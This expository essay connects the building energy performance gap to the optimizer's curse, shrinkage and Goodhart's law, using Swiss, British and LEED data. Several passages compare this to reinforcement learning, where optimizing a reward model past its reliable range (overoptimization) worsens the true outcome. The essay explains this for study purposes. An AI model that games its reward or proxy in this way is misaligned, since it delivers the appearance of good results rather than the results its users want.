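# Optimizing Against Imperfect Simulators: Evidence from the Building Energy Performance Gap

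## Energy models, measured energy use and the gap between them

The building energy performance gap is the difference between the energy use a computer model predicts for a building and the use its meters record. Architects and engineers run such models long before construction starts, when mistakes are cheaper to correct. Governments use them to write building codes and issue energy ratings. Buildings often use more or less energy than predicted. Researchers have documented this mismatch since the mid-1990s and at first called it a "credibility gap", as Odeh (2025) recounts in *Mitigating the Building Energy Performance Gap*.

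People use energy models to choose between options as well as to forecast consumption, though much of the literature treats the performance gap as a forecasting problem. For example, a designer might compare ten facades and keep the one with the lowest calculated consumption, or a landlord might pick the renovation that most improves the rating. If the scores contain errors, the winning option is more likely than the others to have been scored too favourably, so it is likely to perform worse than its score. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. How much of the performance gap it explains is an open question, which matters beyond buildings because developers of AI systems also optimize against imperfect models.

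### How an energy model works

An energy model is a physics-based simulation of a building's energy use. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Building Energy Modeling 101*, the user enters the building's geometry and materials, its lighting, heating, cooling and ventilation systems, the efficiency of their components, and schedules for occupancy, lights, plugged-in appliances and thermostats. The program combines these inputs with local weather data. Because the model works from a physical description, it can simulate a building that hasn't been built yet. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, considers this the main advantage of the approach in its handbook chapter *Energy Estimating and Modeling Methods*.

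The core of the calculation is a heat balance. Heat leaves a room through the walls, roof and windows (the envelope) and with the air that escapes. Heat enters from the sun and from the people, lamps and machines inside, which engineers call internal heat gains. In winter the losses usually exceed the gains, and the heating has to supply the difference to hold the thermostat setting. For a wall the loss is simple to calculate:

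heat loss in watts = U-value × area × (indoor temperature − outdoor temperature)

A wall's U-value is the number of watts that pass through one square metre for each degree of difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. The planners of a student residence in Geneva assumed a U-value of 0.09, but Cozza, Chambers and colleagues (2019) report in *GAPxPLORE*, a study for the Swiss Federal Office of Energy, that the value measured in the field was 0.12. At 20°C indoors and 0°C outdoors, 100 square metres of wall would lose 180 watts at the assumed value and 240 watts at the measured one. If sun, people and appliances supply 100 watts, and everything else is ignored, the heating has to deliver 140 watts instead of the planned 80. Heat loss is one third higher than planned, but heating demand is three quarters higher, because the heat gains stay the same. Well-insulated buildings are especially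 sensitive to such errors because these gains offset most of their heat loss.

A full program repeats the balance for every zone and each of the year's 8,760 hours. It carries stored heat from one hour to the next, because sunshine that falls on a concrete floor at noon still warms the room in the evening. In EnergyPlus, the US government's simulation engine, some of the heat from people and lamps goes straight into the air, while the rest travels as radiation that the room's surfaces absorb and release later. *Simulation General (SG)*, guidance from the US national laboratory PNNL, requires programs used for code compliance to handle hourly changes in occupancy, lighting, equipment and thermostat settings, with separate schedules for each day of the week and for holidays. The program then uses the efficiency of the boiler, heat pump or chiller to calculate the fuel or electricity needed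 to add or remove the heat. Dividing the year's total by the floor area gives the energy use intensity (EUI), often in kilowatt-hours per square metre.

### Compliance figures and forecasts

A modeller can use the same program to forecast a building's energy use or to do a compliance calculation. For a forecast, the modeller enters the best available estimates of the building's weather, its occupants and their schedules. For a compliance calculation, a code or rating scheme prescribes many of these inputs so that officials can compare buildings on equal terms. Swiss standards, for example, assume an indoor temperature of 20°C in homes, regardless of who lives there.

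In one compliance route of the American standard 90.1, the designer models the proposed building and a baseline version of it, which is close to what the 2004 edition of the standard required. The proposal passes if its regulated energy use does not exceed the baseline's multiplied by a set factor. Unrealistic opening hours would distort both results, so much of that error cancels when the designer compares them with each other, but not when someone compares either with a utility bill. ASHRAE's *Proposed Addendum cs to Standard 90.1-2022* (2025), a draft for public review, states in a note that neither result is a prediction of actual consumption or cost. The reasons listed include occupancy, operation and maintenance, weather, the precision of the tool, and energy uses that the procedure leaves out.

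Sometimes a building's energy rating and its meter measure different things. Swiss ratings use "weighted" energy, which counts each unit of electricity twice, gas and oil once, and electricity from the building's own solar panels not at all. A heat pump that draws 20 kilowatt-hours per square metre therefore appears as 20 on the meter and 40 in the rating. Cozza and colleagues describe these weighting factors as mainly political, so their study focuses on final energy, which is what the owner's meter records and the owner pays for.

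What a gap means therefore depends on which prediction sits on the other side of the subtraction. Reviewers distinguish three kinds, a scheme that van Dronkelaar, Dowson and colleagues (2016), in a *Corrigendum* to their own review, credit to Burman's doctoral thesis of the same year:

- The regulatory gap compares metered use with a compliance calculation.
- The static gap compares metered use with a performance model, whose inputs describe the expected use of the actual building.
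- The dynamic gap compares metered use with a calibrated model, whose inputs analysts have adjusted to match measurements, and follows the building over time in order to diagnose faults.

The Geneva residence shows how much the gap depends on which calculation is compared with metered use. Metered use was 81% above the original calculation. Cozza and colleagues report that it was still 13% above the model after analysts corrected the model for what they observed in the building. *The Role of Occupants in Buildings' Energy Performance Gap* (Mahdavi, Berger and colleagues, 2021) lists what appears to be the same building, with metered use 81% above the standard calculation and 1% below the simulation.

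A regulatory gap can arise without any error in the model's physics. In the wall example, if the occupants keep the room at 21°C instead of the standard 20°C, the planned wall loses 189 watts and the heating supplies 89, which is 11% more than the 80 in the compliance figure. Researchers found real evidence of the same kind in a Swiss block of 82 flats, which they monitored for three years. The original calculation was 160 megajoules per square metre a year, but the meters recorded 246, or 54% more. When the researchers put metered values such as indoor temperature and water consumption into the model, it gave 251, within about 2% of the metered total. The match is more convincing because they measured these inputs instead of tuning them until the totals agreed. Still, this is one building, and errors of opposite sign can cancel in a total.

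Differences between occupants cannot explain the whole gap, however. Cozza and colleagues point out that differences in how much households heat and how much sun sites get should largely cancel out in a big sample, yet the averages also differ from the calculations. Buildings with poor ratings tend to use less energy than calculated, and buildings with good ratings tend to use more. Either the standard inputs are wrong on average, in different ways for different kinds of building, or there is another cause. Donn (2025), introducing a collection of papers in *Simulation and the building performance gap*, expects a gap to persist even with well-trained modellers and realistic inputs, since it is a misconception that a model of reality can predict the future. That is a fair warning about single buildings, but it does not explain why the errors do not average out over thousands of them.

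### Proposed causes

Researchers have proposed many causes for the gap. The program may simplify the physics, such as how massive walls store heat. The modeller may enter wrong inputs, and one study found that simulated surface areas differed from the real ones by 8% on average. Builders may install the insulation poorly. Controls may run the ventilation at the wrong hours. Occupants may open windows for long periods, or install a professional kitchen where the designers had planned an ordinary one. The weather may differ from the weather file, particularly if the modeller chose the wrong station.

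Nobody has divided the gap among these causes with much precision. In *A Review of the Energy Performance Gap and Its Underlying Causes* (2016), van Dronkelaar and colleagues estimate that uncertain model specifications affect the energy use of non-domestic buildings by 20 to 60%, occupant behaviour by 10 to 80%, and poor operation by 15 to 80%. These ranges are too wide and overlap too much to rank the causes. Mahdavi and colleagues found too little evidence that occupants, who get much of the blame, are the main cause. Only 44% of the studies they reviewed had collected data on what occupants did, and 60% gave no information on whether or how they had adjusted for weather and other differences. When nobody has measured behaviour, researchers can easily attribute to occupants whatever part of the gap they can't otherwise explain.

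Causes of the gap can also offset one another. One Swiss study of older buildings found that the standard calculation used U-values that were too high, which overstates heating, and indoor temperatures that were too low, which understates it, so the two errors partly cancelled. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a model is right, which matters when someone uses the model to choose between insulating the walls and replacing the thermostat.

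Cozza and colleagues list five frequent causes of the gap, but selection by score is not among them. Odeh comes closer by including over-optimistic prediction among the causes that affect all stages of a project. The omission may be natural, because selection works through defects such as a leaky wall or a wrong schedule and is not itself a defect of that kind. If a model overstates the savings from one product and understates those from another, a person who ranks products by calculated savings will buy too much of the first.

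### Optimizers and blind spots

Here, an optimizer is any process that picks the option with the best score. NLR's *Building Energy Modeling*, a page from the US national laboratory that maintains EnergyPlus, lists design, code compliance, green certification, tax and utility incentives, and real-time control among the uses of energy models. These uses involve three kinds of optimizer.

Algorithms are the most literal kind of optimizer. A search program can try thousands of combinations of glazing, insulation and shading and return the one with the lowest calculated energy use, and a controller can use a model to choose the next hours of heating. Design teams do something similar by hand, with fewer trials and more judgement. An experienced engineer may reject a result that looks too good, but a search program will do so only if someone has programmed that check. The third kind is builders,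 owners and assessors whose subsidy, sale price or next contract depends on a building's energy rating. In a growing number of Swiss cantons, for example, an owner needs an energy certificate to qualify for renovation subsidies. These people can improve the building, but some can also improve the rating by changing an input to the calculation, such as an assumed U-value, without changing the building.

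All three can benefit from a blind spot, which is something real that a simulator's score does not reflect because the simulator omits it or gets it wrong. For example, the original model of the Geneva residence assumed far fewer closed window shades than the analysts later observed. Closed shades steadily covered 40% of the bedroom windows, so some of the sunlight that the model counted as heating never reached the rooms. In the wall example, if 40 of the 100 watts of gains come from the sun and the shades stay down, the heating has to supply 120 watts instead of 80.

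Nobody has shown that the designers in Geneva exploited this blind spot, and it would have widened the gap even if they had never compared two designs. A search program using the same model, however, would tend to enlarge the south-facing windows, because larger windows bring in more calculated sunshine. Each enlargement would make the building depend more on sunshine that the occupants shut out, so the search would move the design towards a blind spot the model already had. An error that adds the same amount to every option would do less harm, because it would not change their ranking. Blind spots can also have the opposite effect on energy use. In another Swiss building, the occupants adjusted their blinds by hand in a way that let in more sun than expected, and heating use fell.

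### Reward models and training in simulation

Machine learning has a similar structure. A policy is the rule or model that chooses actions or outputs, such as a program that decides when to run a boiler or a language model that produces the next words of an answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), developers train a policy by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Real-world trials can be slow, expensive or dangerous, so developers often run them in simulation. They can put a heating controller through hundreds of simulated winters before connecting it to a real building. For language models, people cannot grade millions of answers, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, commonly choices between two answers, and train a reward model to predict them. They then train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The simulator and the reward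 model are both proxies, measures that people optimize in place of the outcome they want. If optimization continues past the point where the true outcome starts to get worse, researchers call this overoptimization. Energy models differ from reward models in that they rest mainly on known physics rather than examples, so the two may make different kinds of errors. RL can also optimize a proxy far harder than a design team does.

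For buildings, the central question is which parts of the performance gap come from optimization and which would exist without it. A direct test would use one model and two otherwise similar groups of buildings. Someone would choose the designs in the first group by their model scores, while chance or habit would determine those in the second. The average error in the second group would be the gap that exists anyway, and any additional shortfall in the first would be due to selection. This comparison is hard to arrange with real buildings. The direction of a gap is only a rough substitute, because selection should tend to produce buildings that use more energy than predicted, but so do bad workmanship and badly set controls.

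Many old houses show the opposite gap, using less energy than their certificates predict. This gap is easier to interpret because nobody chose those houses for their scores. One likely reason for it, which doesn't involve optimization, is that the calculations assume walls lose more heat than they do. When researchers took more than 100 measurements on Swiss walls built before 1985, they found that the U-values used in calculations exceeded the measured ones by 10 to 200%.

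## Why the option that scores best in a model tends to disappoint

Suppose a designer uses an energy model to compare three facades, each of which would actually cut a building's energy use by 20%. The model has no overall bias, but each estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation (SD, a measure of its typical size) of 10 percentage points. If the designer picks the facade with the highest estimated saving, that estimate will average 28.5%, but the building will still save 20%. Choosing the highest estimate causes the shortfall, because that estimate usually includes an error in the facade's favour.

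### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 article. In their basic example, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), three options each have a true value of zero, and their estimates have an SD of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. A decision maker who takes it at face value will therefore be disappointed by 0.85 SDs on average, or 8.5 points for the facades.

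The disappointment grows with the number of options. If F(v) is the chance that one estimate falls below a value v, the chance that n independent estimates all fall below it is F(v)^n. The average of the highest estimate follows from this:

expected highest estimate = ∫ v × n × F(v)^(n−1) × f(v) dv

Here f(v) is the probability density of a single estimate. For normally distributed errors, the integral is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.54 with ten and about 2.51 with a hundred. The winning facade would have an estimated saving of 35% among ten candidates and 45% among a hundred, though every candidate actually saves 20%.

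The curse occurs even when errors don't follow a bell curve. The option with the highest estimate, the pick, has at least as high an estimate as the truly best option and at most as high a true value, so its overestimate is at least as large. The best option's overestimate averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The pick's average overestimate is therefore at least zero, and it is above zero whenever errors sometimes lead to picking an option other than the best one.

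Expected disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, because only error then separates their estimates. When their true values differ, the best option is more often chosen because it is better. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to the article, give figures for three options whose true values are spaced one standard deviation (SD) of the error apart. The decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and should expect a disappointment of 0.54 SDs. The original article reported 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation. At a spacing of two SDs, the corrected figure is 0.21 instead of 0.05, even though the decision maker picks the best option 92% of the time.

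Errors that the options share cause less disappointment on average. Smith and Winkler describe two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by the same amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker will pick an option with a high estimate. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the pick is too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average disappointment is zero. Energy estimates for different designs share many errors because the runs use the same weather file and often the same occupancy schedule. Suppose the facade error of 10 points combines a shared part with an SD of 8 and a part with an SD of 6 that varies between facades. Only the varying part affects the choice, so ten candidates produce an expected disappointment of about 9 points instead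 of 15.

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that a decision maker may choose well and still be too optimistic about the result. In Gelman's example, someone picks the better of two options in each of many separate situations, and averaging the expected payoffs overstates the value of the whole decision tree. The same can happen in a retrofit programme if an assessor picks the measure with the higher calculated saving for each house and the programme adds up the predictions. With two equally good measures per house and the same model error of 10 points, the programme would overestimate its savings by 5.6 points, however many houses took part. Selection can therefore explain why errors don't average out over thousands of buildings, which random error alone cannot explain.

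### Shrinkage and regression toward the mean

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the model's output as one noisy piece of evidence and to combine it with a prior, which is what the decision maker would have expected without the model. If true savings and model errors both follow normal distributions and are independent, Bayes' rule gives:

corrected saving = prior mean + w × (model estimate − prior mean)

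w = prior SD² / (prior SD² + error SD²)

Suppose similar projects have saved 20% on average, with an SD of 5 points, and the model's error has an SD of 10 points. The weight w is then 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2. If the model's estimate for a new project is 40%, it is 20 points above the prior mean. The designer should keep only a fifth of this excess and expect a saving of 24%. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage. It is large here because the SD of the model's error is twice that of real savings. With an error SD of 5 points, the same estimate would shrink only to 30%.

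Shrinkage can also change which option wins. A second project might have an estimated saving of 30% but be of a kind that the model predicts well, with an error SD of 5 points. Its corrected saving would be 25%, which is higher than the corrected saving of the project estimated at 40%. If the model is equally reliable for every option and the prior is the same, shrinkage changes the expected savings but not the ranking.

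A decision maker who ranks options by corrected estimates should, on average, get the estimated result. Ben-Haim objects that the probability distributions needed for the correction are hard to obtain. Metered savings from earlier projects are one source, but they may mislead if the new project differs from the old ones. Ben-Haim suggests setting a minimum acceptable result and choosing the option that can absorb the largest error before it falls below that minimum. Suppose one project has an estimated saving of 40% with an error SD of 10 points, and another has an estimated saving of 30% with an error SD of 5 points. If the owner needs a saving of 15%, the margins are 2.5 and 3 SDs, so the second project is safer. If the owner needs 25%, the margins are 1.5 and 1 SDs, so the first is safer.

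The shrinkage formula also applies to options that nobody chose. In the worked example, the average project estimated at 40% falls 16 points short, and one estimated at 30% falls 8 points short. A project estimated at 10% should save 18%, more than the model calculated. This is regression toward the mean, in which cases with extreme predictions tend to have less extreme outcomes when predictions and outcomes are imperfectly correlated. A chart of shortfalls against predicted savings would slope upwards for any model with this kind of error, even if nobody had used its results.

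### Simulation optimization bias

A developer who trains a heating controller in simulation faces a related problem. Weather, occupants and equipment vary, so the developer scores each policy on a sample of simulated conditions and keeps the one with the best average. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how far this average overstates what is possible. Let J(θ) be the average score of policy θ over all the conditions the simulator could generate, and let Ĵn(θ) be its average over a sample of n conditions. The simulation optimization bias is then:

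bias = E[max Ĵn(θ)] − max J(θ)

Both maxima run over all the policies, and E is the average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. The bias cannot be negative because, in every sample, the winning score is at least as high as each policy's score. The average winning score is therefore at least as high as each policy's average score, J(θ), including the highest J(θ). This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages.

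Suppose one controller setting saves 30% in mild winters and 10% in cold ones, while another does the reverse. If mild and cold winters are equally common, both settings save 20% on average. A developer who simulates a single winter will always find a setting that saves 30%, which is 10 points above its true average. With two winters, half the samples contain one of each kind and show 20% for both settings. The other half still show 30% for one of them. The winning score therefore averages 25%, a bias of 5 points. With four winters, the bias drops to 3.75 points.

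Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected bias never increases as the developer adds conditions. If the developer leaves out each condition in turn and chooses the best policy for each smaller sample, the average of those best scores is at least as high as the score of any single policy on the full sample. But the bias can shrink slowly. In their example, a catapult stands on either Mars or Venus, and its passenger wants to fly as low as possible without knowing which planet it is. After 30 sampled planets, the bias was still about 0.9 metres.

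The bias measures only part of the developer's disappointment. It is the difference between the winning score and the best achievable average, but the winning policy may not achieve that average. The expected loss from choosing an inferior policy adds to the disappointment.

The derivation also assumes that the real building comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones, so it leaves out errors that every simulated condition shares. If the window shades are open in every simulated winter, as they largely were in the original model of the Geneva residence, simulating a thousand winters will bring the bias close to zero but won't correct the error about shades. Muratore and colleagues randomized properties such as mass and friction when they trained their balancing robots, but randomization protects only against errors in the properties a developer thinks to vary.

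### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, which often occur together.

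Regressional Goodhart generalizes the optimizer's curse. Anyone who selects for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. British energy performance certificates (EPCs) are an example. An assessor surveys the home, and software turns the survey into a rating, usually from 1 to 100, and a band from G to A. *Quantifying the Measurement Error on England and Wales EPC Ratings* (Crawley et al., 2019) compared repeat ratings of 1.6 million existing homes. On the second certificate, 33% of homes were in a higher band, which renovation might explain, but 19% were in a lower one. From the spread between ratings, the paper estimated that the error has a standard deviation of about 8 points at a rating of 35 and 2.4 points at a rating of 85. It also estimated that 24% of the homes that belong in band D are rated C. An investor who buys only C-rated homes will buy some of these D homes and miss the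 C homes that were rated D by mistake.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a design into a region where the usual relationship between measure and goal breaks down. Insulation may be an example. In *EPC Accuracy Research Project*, a study for the UK government, Few, Godoy Shimizu and colleagues (2026) review field measurements in which poorly insulated homes lost less heat than the official model calculated, while well-insulated homes lost more. They suggest that careless construction traps pockets of still air in an uninsulated wall, which reduces heat loss, but lets air move around thick insulation and carry heat past it. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, a designer who keeps adding insulation to improve the score is moving toward conditions in which the model underestimates heat loss.

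Causal Goodhart occurs when improving the measure changes its relationship to the goal. Take 100 square metres of wall with a U-value of 1, in a home that the occupants can only afford to heat to 18°C. When it is 0°C outside, the wall loses 1,800 watts. Insulation that halves the U-value should reduce this to 900 watts, but if the occupants now heat the home to 20°C, the wall loses 1,000. The saving is then 800 watts instead of the predicted 900, even though the calculation used the correct U-value. Researchers call this the rebound effect. Few and colleagues report that British homes in band G were on average 2.5°C colder than those in bands A and B, which is consistent with rebound. This difference does not prove that a particular home gets warmer after a retrofit, and the official model already assumes lower average temperatures in inefficient homes.

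Manheim and Garrabrant also count it as causal Goodhart when someone changes a metric directly without changing the conditions it is supposed to reflect. This can happen without any intention to mislead. A revised method for rating non-domestic buildings in England and Wales took effect in June 2022. Melendez-Ramos and Vergara-Alert (2026), in *EPC Mirage*, found that of 106,228 premises with certificates from before and after the revision, 80.5% received better ratings. The gains were concentrated among premises that relied on electricity, whose carbon weighting depends on the grid. Aggregate indicators of metered energy showed no comparable change, although they were not linked to the individual premises. The better ratings may reflect a real fall in carbon emissions, but a government that counted them as progress in retrofitting would be crediting building owners for changes in how electricity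 is generated.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. When a British assessor cannot establish the age of a home's windows, the rules require assuming an old type, which lowers the rating. One assessor, whom Few and colleagues quote from a 2022 thesis, said the rule was meant to stop sellers from inflating their scores. In retrofit schemes, assessors can instead use it to inflate the calculated carbon saving, because it lowers the score before the work. Another assessor described pressure on self-employed assessors to follow the wishes of whoever pays them. These interviews show that the incentive exists, but not how many assessors act on it.

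### Disappointment and harm

Optimizing an imperfect model can lead to disappointment or, more seriously, harm. In this section, disappointment means that the chosen option is still a good one but performs worse than the model predicted, which is a reason to lower expectations. Harm means that further optimization makes the true outcome worse, which is a reason to stop earlier or use a different model.

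In the worked example with shrinkage, the chosen project saves less on average than the model calculates, but a wider search still finds better projects. True savings have a mean of 20% and an SD of 5 percentage points, and the model's error has an SD of 10 points. The best-scoring of ten projects has, on average, a calculated saving of 37% and a true saving of 23.4%. For the best-scoring of a hundred, the averages are 48% and 25.6%. The gap grows from about 14 points to 22, but the wider search is still worthwhile if it takes little effort.

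Whether harm follows depends partly on the tail of the error distribution, which determines how often very large errors occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the score as the true outcome plus an error, and calculate how the true outcome changes as selection by score becomes stricter. In the first three cases below, the error is independent of the true outcome.

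| Error and true outcome | True outcome as selection gets stricter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both normal | Keeps rising, but by less than the score | Disappointment |
| Exponential error, outcome with an upper limit | Rises, then levels off | Disappointment; further selection is useless |
| Power-law error, outcome with an upper limit | Rises, then falls back to the average of unselected options | Harm past the peak |
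| Error with the thickest tail where the outcome is worst | Can fall without limit | Harm |

Power-law errors are much more likely than normally distributed errors to be very large. In a building register, they might come from typing mistakes. Suppose there are 10,000 designs whose true savings are spread evenly between 0 and 40%. The model is exact except for 1% of the designs, where a misplaced decimal point adds between 100 and 1,000 percentage points to the calculated saving. If an investor picks the top 10% by score, they get the 100 designs with mistakes and the 900 best of the rest, and the average true saving is 36%. If they pick only the top 1%, every design has a mistake. The average true saving is then 20%, the same as for a random draw, because the mistakes are unrelated to the true savings.

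A high overall correlation between score and outcome does little to prevent the top-scoring option from disappointing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors are thick-tailed, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive even at a correlation of 0.99. Stricter selection helps when the true outcome has the thicker tail, because an extreme score is then more likely to reflect an extreme success.

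Even a common, moderate error can cause harm if it concerns the thing that the optimizer changes. Suppose the model predicts that enlarging a south-facing window will add 10 units of solar heat and 6 units of heat loss, so that heating demand falls by 4. If the occupants keep the shades down and block half of the added solar heat, heating demand rises by 1 instead. Every enlargement, including the first, then improves the score but makes the building worse.

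Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study errors that depend on the true outcome. When both follow normal distributions, the fraction of a high score that shows up in the true outcome is:

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance (the SD squared) of the true outcomes, b is the variance of the errors, and c is their covariance, which is negative if the model tends to overrate poor options. When c is zero, the formula gives the same w as in shrinkage. In the worked example, where a = 25 and b = 100, a correlation of −0.6 between error and true saving makes c equal to −30 and w equal to −0.08. For a project with a calculated saving of 40%, the expected true saving is then 18.5%, less than the average project saves. Majka and El-Mhamdi's theorem excludes this case because it assumes that true outcomes vary more than errors do. In the case it covers,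 which they call benign, the score becomes a poor guide among the top options but the true outcome keeps rising.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a harmful case with a recommendation algorithm. The measure used to select the algorithm had one wrong parameter, which understated how strongly past recommendations shape a user's taste. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that scored best on the measure, at 61,099, had a true score of 986, while another setting would have achieved a true score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present the simulation as evidence about real platforms, but an energy model with one wrong assumption about shades has the same structure.

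In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper on language models, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that thin-tailed errors still allow large true gains if they are independent of true quality, while thick-tailed errors can return the true outcome to its starting level. The two reward models they tested appeared to have thin tails. However, they doubt that the errors are independent of quality, so dependence is more likely than thick tails to explain the overoptimization measured in other experiments.

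### Five predictions

If selection by score contributes to the performance gap, five patterns should appear in the data, though some of them have other possible causes.

1. The shortfall grows with the predicted advantage. In the worked example it is 8 points for a predicted saving of 30% and 16 points for 40%. This pattern cannot show that anyone optimized anything, because regression toward the mean also produces it in options that nobody chose. The rating errors that Crawley and colleagues estimated would have this effect in a random sample of homes.

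2. Chosen options fall short by more than unchosen ones. Among three equally good facades, the winner's estimate is on average 8.5 points too high and the losers' estimates are 4.2 points too low. Owners rarely build the losers, so researchers need cases in which chance or habit made some of the choices. They should also compare options with the same predicted saving. If the errors are independent and random, and the chooser saw only the estimates, the difference should then disappear. If it persists, someone may have influenced the inputs, or the search may have moved towards a blind spot.

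3. Shortfalls concentrate in the measures that the model overrates, since people who rank by calculated savings buy too many of them. To test this, researchers need to know the model's errors from another source, such as laboratory measurements. If they identify the overrated measures by their shortfalls, the argument is circular.

4. Ratings bunch just past thresholds without a matching improvement at the meter. Random assessment errors would blur a threshold, so a spike suggests that people aimed for it. They may have done so honestly, by adding insulation until the home reached the next band. If they changed only the inputs, homes just above and just below the threshold should use about the same amount of energy.

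5. A wider search widens the gap. This is easiest to test on a computer, where researchers can raise the number of candidate designs from ten to a hundred and keep everything else the same, with a more detailed model standing in for the real building. They should record the true performance as well as the gap. If it improves more slowly than the score, the search is producing disappointment, and if it gets worse while the score improves, the search is doing harm.

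## Comparisons of predicted and metered energy in finished buildings

Once people have occupied a building for a year, researchers can compare the design-stage prediction with the energy bills. Such comparisons can show whether buildings with larger predicted savings fall further short of them, but researchers can't easily use them to separate the effect of choosing designs for their predicted performance from ordinary prediction error. One of the larger data sets covers American buildings certified under LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), a rating system that the US Green Building Council introduced in 2000.

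### Predictions and energy bills in LEED buildings

LEED awards a design team more points the more its model of the proposed building improves on a baseline model from the American standard 90.1. Frankel and Turner (2008), in *How Accurate is Energy Modeling in the Market?*, compared these models with a year of energy data for 91 certified buildings. They took the predictions from the certification files and did not correct them for the actual weather or opening hours. Their study therefore tests energy modelling as design teams practise it, rather than how well the software would do with the right inputs.

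For the 71 buildings with energy use similar to that of offices, the predictions were good on average. Metered EUI was 92% of the design figure. The teams predicted an average saving of 25% against the baseline, and the saving calculated from bills was 28%.

Predictions for individual buildings were much worse. Over half of the 71 buildings differed from their design EUI by more than 25%. Of all 71, 30% used much less energy than predicted and 25% used much more. At the extremes, one building used less than half the predicted energy and another used nearly three times as much. A quarter of the buildings saved more than 50%, although no team had predicted savings that large, and 21% used more energy than the baseline they were meant to improve on.

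The close match between 25% and 28% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measured saving also depends on a model:

measured saving = (modelled baseline EUI − metered EUI) / modelled baseline EUI

Suppose a team models a baseline of 100 and a design of 75, and the finished building uses 75. The measured saving is 25%, as predicted. But if an ordinary new building would really have used 80, the true saving is only 6%. Frankel and Turner found reasons to doubt the modelled baselines. The office baselines ranged from about 35 to more than 155 thousand British thermal units per square foot a year (kBtu/sf; one kBtu/sf is about 3.2 kilowatt-hours per square metre). Their average was within 5% of the average for existing American offices, although many in the industry believed the standard was much stricter than common practice.

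The baseline also depends on the equipment the team chooses. A team that plans a ground-source heat pump has to beat a more efficient baseline than one that plans an air-cooled system, and Frankel and Turner suggest that this may discourage efficient equipment. The median baseline was 56 kBtu/sf for buildings at the two highest certification levels, compared with 87 and 96 at the two lower ones. A team that wanted only the points would have a reason to pick equipment with a less efficient baseline, though the study did not examine whether any team did so.

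The other 20 buildings were mainly laboratories, data centres and health care buildings, and their predictions were too low even on average. The median design EUI was 110 kBtu/sf and the median metered EUI was 253. Frankel and Turner conclude that designers poorly understand how such buildings perform. LEED's rule that teams enter plugged-in equipment as a fixed 25% of total energy may have contributed, since computers or laboratory equipment can use far more. Selection is not needed to explain such a large error across a whole class of buildings.

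### How much of a predicted advantage survives

Among the 71 office-like buildings, those with a design EUI below about 40 kBtu/sf tended to use more energy than predicted, and those above about 90 tended to use less. The regression of metered on design EUI had an r² of 0.33, so the design figures accounted for a third of the variance in metered use. The correlation r is the square root, about 0.57. Frankel and Turner also note that the metered values were less spread out than the design values. These two facts limit how much of a predicted difference between two buildings should appear at the meter:

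expected metered difference = r × (SD of metered EUI / SD of design EUI) × predicted difference

Because the ratio of the standard deviations is below 1, the multiplier is below 0.57. If one building's design figure is 30 kBtu/sf lower than another's, its metered use should therefore be at most about 17 kBtu/sf lower.

The remaining difference could be even smaller. If each design figure were the metered value plus an independent random error, the multiplier would be r² and only 10 of the 30 units would remain. Metered use also varies randomly, for example when a building has an unusually busy year, so the remaining difference would be between 10 and 17 units.

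The 71 buildings had a median predicted energy use of 66 kBtu/sf and a median metered use of 56. If the regression line passes through these medians with the steepest possible slope, a building designed for 30 would use about 35, and one designed for 100 would use about 75. This reconstruction is rough because a regression line passes through the means rather than the medians, but it fits the pattern that Frankel and Turner describe at both ends of the range.

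They interpret the results at the low end of design EUI as a sign that projects with more ambitious goals produce over-optimistic predictions. Selecting designs by score would have this effect, but so would regression toward the mean. The results at the high end favour regression toward the mean, because metered use in buildings with high design EUIs was also closer to the middle than predicted, and design teams do not normally compete for high energy use. A low design EUI also differs from a large predicted saving, because it partly reflects the building's type and opening hours.

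The average is also hard to explain by optimization. Selection should make chosen designs use more energy than predicted, but these 71 buildings used 8% less on average. Errors in the other direction, such as overstated opening hours, may have hidden an effect of selection, but noisy prediction alone is enough to produce everything Frankel and Turner found in this group.

These comparisons also do not show how far the teams used their certification models to make design decisions. If a team settled the design first and modelled it afterwards for the paperwork, it did not use the model's score to choose the design. Frankel and Turner write that there is little debate that energy models can identify the better of two design strategies. Their data cannot confirm this, because they compare different buildings, not alternative designs for the same building.

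The scores did contain some information about real energy use. In the companion paper *Green Building Performance Evaluation*, Turner and Frankel (2008) grouped LEED buildings by the points they had earned for modelled savings. Median metered EUI was 78 kBtu/sf for buildings with fewer than two points, 62 to 63 in the middle groups and 42 for those with eight to ten points. Only the difference between the top group and the rest was statistically significant. Someone who picked buildings by their points would still have ended up with more efficient ones, although many would have used more energy than predicted. The modelled savings may not explain the whole difference, since owners who pursue ten points may also run their buildings more carefully.

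### Volunteers and large buildings

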